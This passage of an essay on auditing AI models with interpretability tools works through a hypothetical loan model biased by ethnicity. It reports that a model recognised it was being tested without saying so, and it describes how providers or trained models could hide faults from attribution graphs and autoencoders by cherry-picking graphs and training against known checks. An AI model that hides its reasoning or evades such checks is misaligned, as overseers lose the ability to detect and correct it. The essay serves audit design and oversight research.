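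*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate a model's activations into text. One copy of the model describes an activation, and another tries to recover the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate recovery but doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. The descriptions still became more informative during training. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it in its output. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

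Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), moving from ambitious reverse engineering to practical problems. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute is also cautious about monitoring in general, and describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

### Safeguards and what they cost

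Suppose a provider gives a regulator a loan model and attribution graphs in which ethnicity plays no part. The graphs describe a replacement model, so the regulator should test them against the original by changing features and checking how the output changes. The tests should include groups of features, let the model recompute its attention, and try more than one replacement value for whatever they remove. The regulator can also change the ethnicity in an application and see whether the decision changes, which requires no interpretability tool. Because each test takes at least one extra run of the model and the number of possible groups is enormous, interventions are useful for checking the causes shown in a graph but slow for finding missing ones.

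A provider could have edited the transcoder or failed to update it after fine-tuning the model. The regulator can avoid both problems by training a new transcoder on the model as delivered, but this takes thousands of chip-hours even for a 9-billion-parameter model. The regulator also needs the model's weights and some assurance that customers will get the same ones. A recorded fingerprint of the weights, like Somani's, would help provide that assurance.

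Graphs built from neurons don't need a transcoder. Neurons belong to the model, so a provider can't swap them for a set that makes the model look better without changing the model itself. Individual neurons may also be easier to read than researchers used to think. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But a provider can still fine-tune the neurons, and the regulator still has to label many of them.

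The regulator should choose the tool, settings and prompts so that a provider can't pick the most flattering graph. This requires expertise, though the provider may still know better which prompts would expose a problem. Reports should also include the number of graphs the software drew. For example, Patel and colleagues drew graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, used a language model to pick ten for review, and presented two. This is a sensible way to find interesting mechanisms, but a provider could use it to find two innocent-looking graphs in a thousand.

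A graph built with another transcoder won't reveal a cause that acts through the attention patterns, because both graphs treat those patterns as fixed. The regulator needs a method with different limitations. NLAs can reveal traits that the model has inferred from the text, such as a user's gender or occupation, however the information reached the activation being examined. An NLA might therefore reveal that the loan model represents an applicant's ethnicity when it decides. This wouldn't prove that the model uses the information, but the regulator would know what to vary next.

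Extra methods bring extra false alarms. If five independent checks each flag 5% of honest models, the chance that an honest model sets off at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%.$$

Somebody then has to investigate, and honest tools disagree often enough that the investigation may settle nothing.

The share of influence that ends in error nodes is much easier to report, because the software can calculate it from the graph it has already built. If 39% of backward walks end in error nodes, a graph without ethnicity features gives the regulator evidence about at most the other 61%. A provider should have to report this figure for each prompt, since a good average could hide a bad result on the few applications that mention ethnicity. The figure does not show whether causes are hidden in attention.

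Finally, the developer should keep at least one of the regulator's tools out of training and out of repeated selection between models, so that the model hasn't adapted to it. The developer then loses a potentially useful training signal. The regulator also has to be able to verify that the tool was kept out, for example through training records, which a developer may not want to share.

### What search engines can teach an auditor

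Auditors should benefit from combining signals, as search engines did against spam. A provider that has lowered the influence of ethnicity in a graph still has to pass a check with an NLA and a test in which auditors change the application directly. The benefit depends on the signals failing independently, though, and the saliency maps that Heo and colleagues attacked often failed together.

Unpredictable rules help for a similar reason. CircuitBreaker was trained against one known scoring method, and a provider could likewise train a model against a known transcoder, pruning rule and list of prompts. An auditor can publish the general method but draw the random seed and the prompts only after receiving the model. However, new settings make the graphs harder to compare with those from the last audit. Concealment also has limits, because hiding a GNN explainer's objective weakened the attacks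 on it but did not stop them.

The comparison with search spam doesn't extend to penalties. Removal from a search index costs a spammer money, but an auditor can't deter new decoy features by punishing an existing one. Deleting the feature changes the model, and penalising the model during training for a suspicious graph rewards it for producing one that looks clean.

Only the provider can respond to a penalty, such as a fine or a refusal to approve the model. Regulators would struggle to prove that a provider meant to mislead them, since transcoders built in good faith also make large errors. Regulators could instead hold providers responsible for misleading graphs, whatever the cause. That would give providers a reason to look for distortions that training produced by accident, but it would also punish some for the tool's ordinary errors.

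### Finding a fault and ruling one out

A graph doesn't have to be very reliable to help an auditor find a fault. Suppose the graph for a denied loan application shows a path from ethnicity to "deny". The auditor follows this lead by changing only the ethnicity in the application, and the model now approves the loan. This experiment proves that the model's decision depended on ethnicity in that case, even if half the other edges in the graph are wrong.

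An auditor has nothing comparable to test when the graph is clean. A clean graph shows that ethnicity played no part only if the transcoder captured the real computation, pruning kept every important cause, the labels are right, and no relevant effect passed through an error node or an attention pattern. These conditions must hold for every application the model might receive, including kinds the auditor didn't think to try.

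Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, draws the same distinction for misaligned models. He is optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment", but says that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). He doesn't expect any current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but thinks that helping with earlier systems would make the research worthwhile.

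How little a clean result tells an auditor depends on how often the check catches real faults. Suppose 10% of loan models have a hidden bias, and a graph-based check flags 80% of those and 5% of the others. A flagged model then has a 64% chance of being biased, and the auditor can follow up with experiments. For a model that passes, the chance is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 2.3\%.$$

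That would be a useful reduction from 10%. But if providers learn to hide biases so well that the check flags only 5% of biased models, the chance that a passing model is biased goes back up to 10%, the same as before the check. The 80% detection rate therefore has to come from tests against people trying to hide something, and no such figure exists for attribution graphs.

Rare faults make the problem harder still. Even if every graph were accurate, finding no fault in graphs for 300 randomly chosen applications would show with 95% confidence only that the fault affects fewer than about 1% of applications. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million such graphs. At the prices Patel and colleagues paid for a small model, labelling those graphs would cost between \$150,000 and \$1.8 million. Labelling them by hand would take at least three million hours.

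Auditors could measure the detection rate by having one team plant a bias and train the model to hide it from graphs, while another team searches without knowing whether a bias is there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a related test of NLAs, in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with NLAs did better than those using the comparison methods, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. A harder test would also train the model to keep the planted fault out of the NLA's descriptions. The detection rate would apply only to the kinds of fault the first team planted and the effort it put into hiding them.
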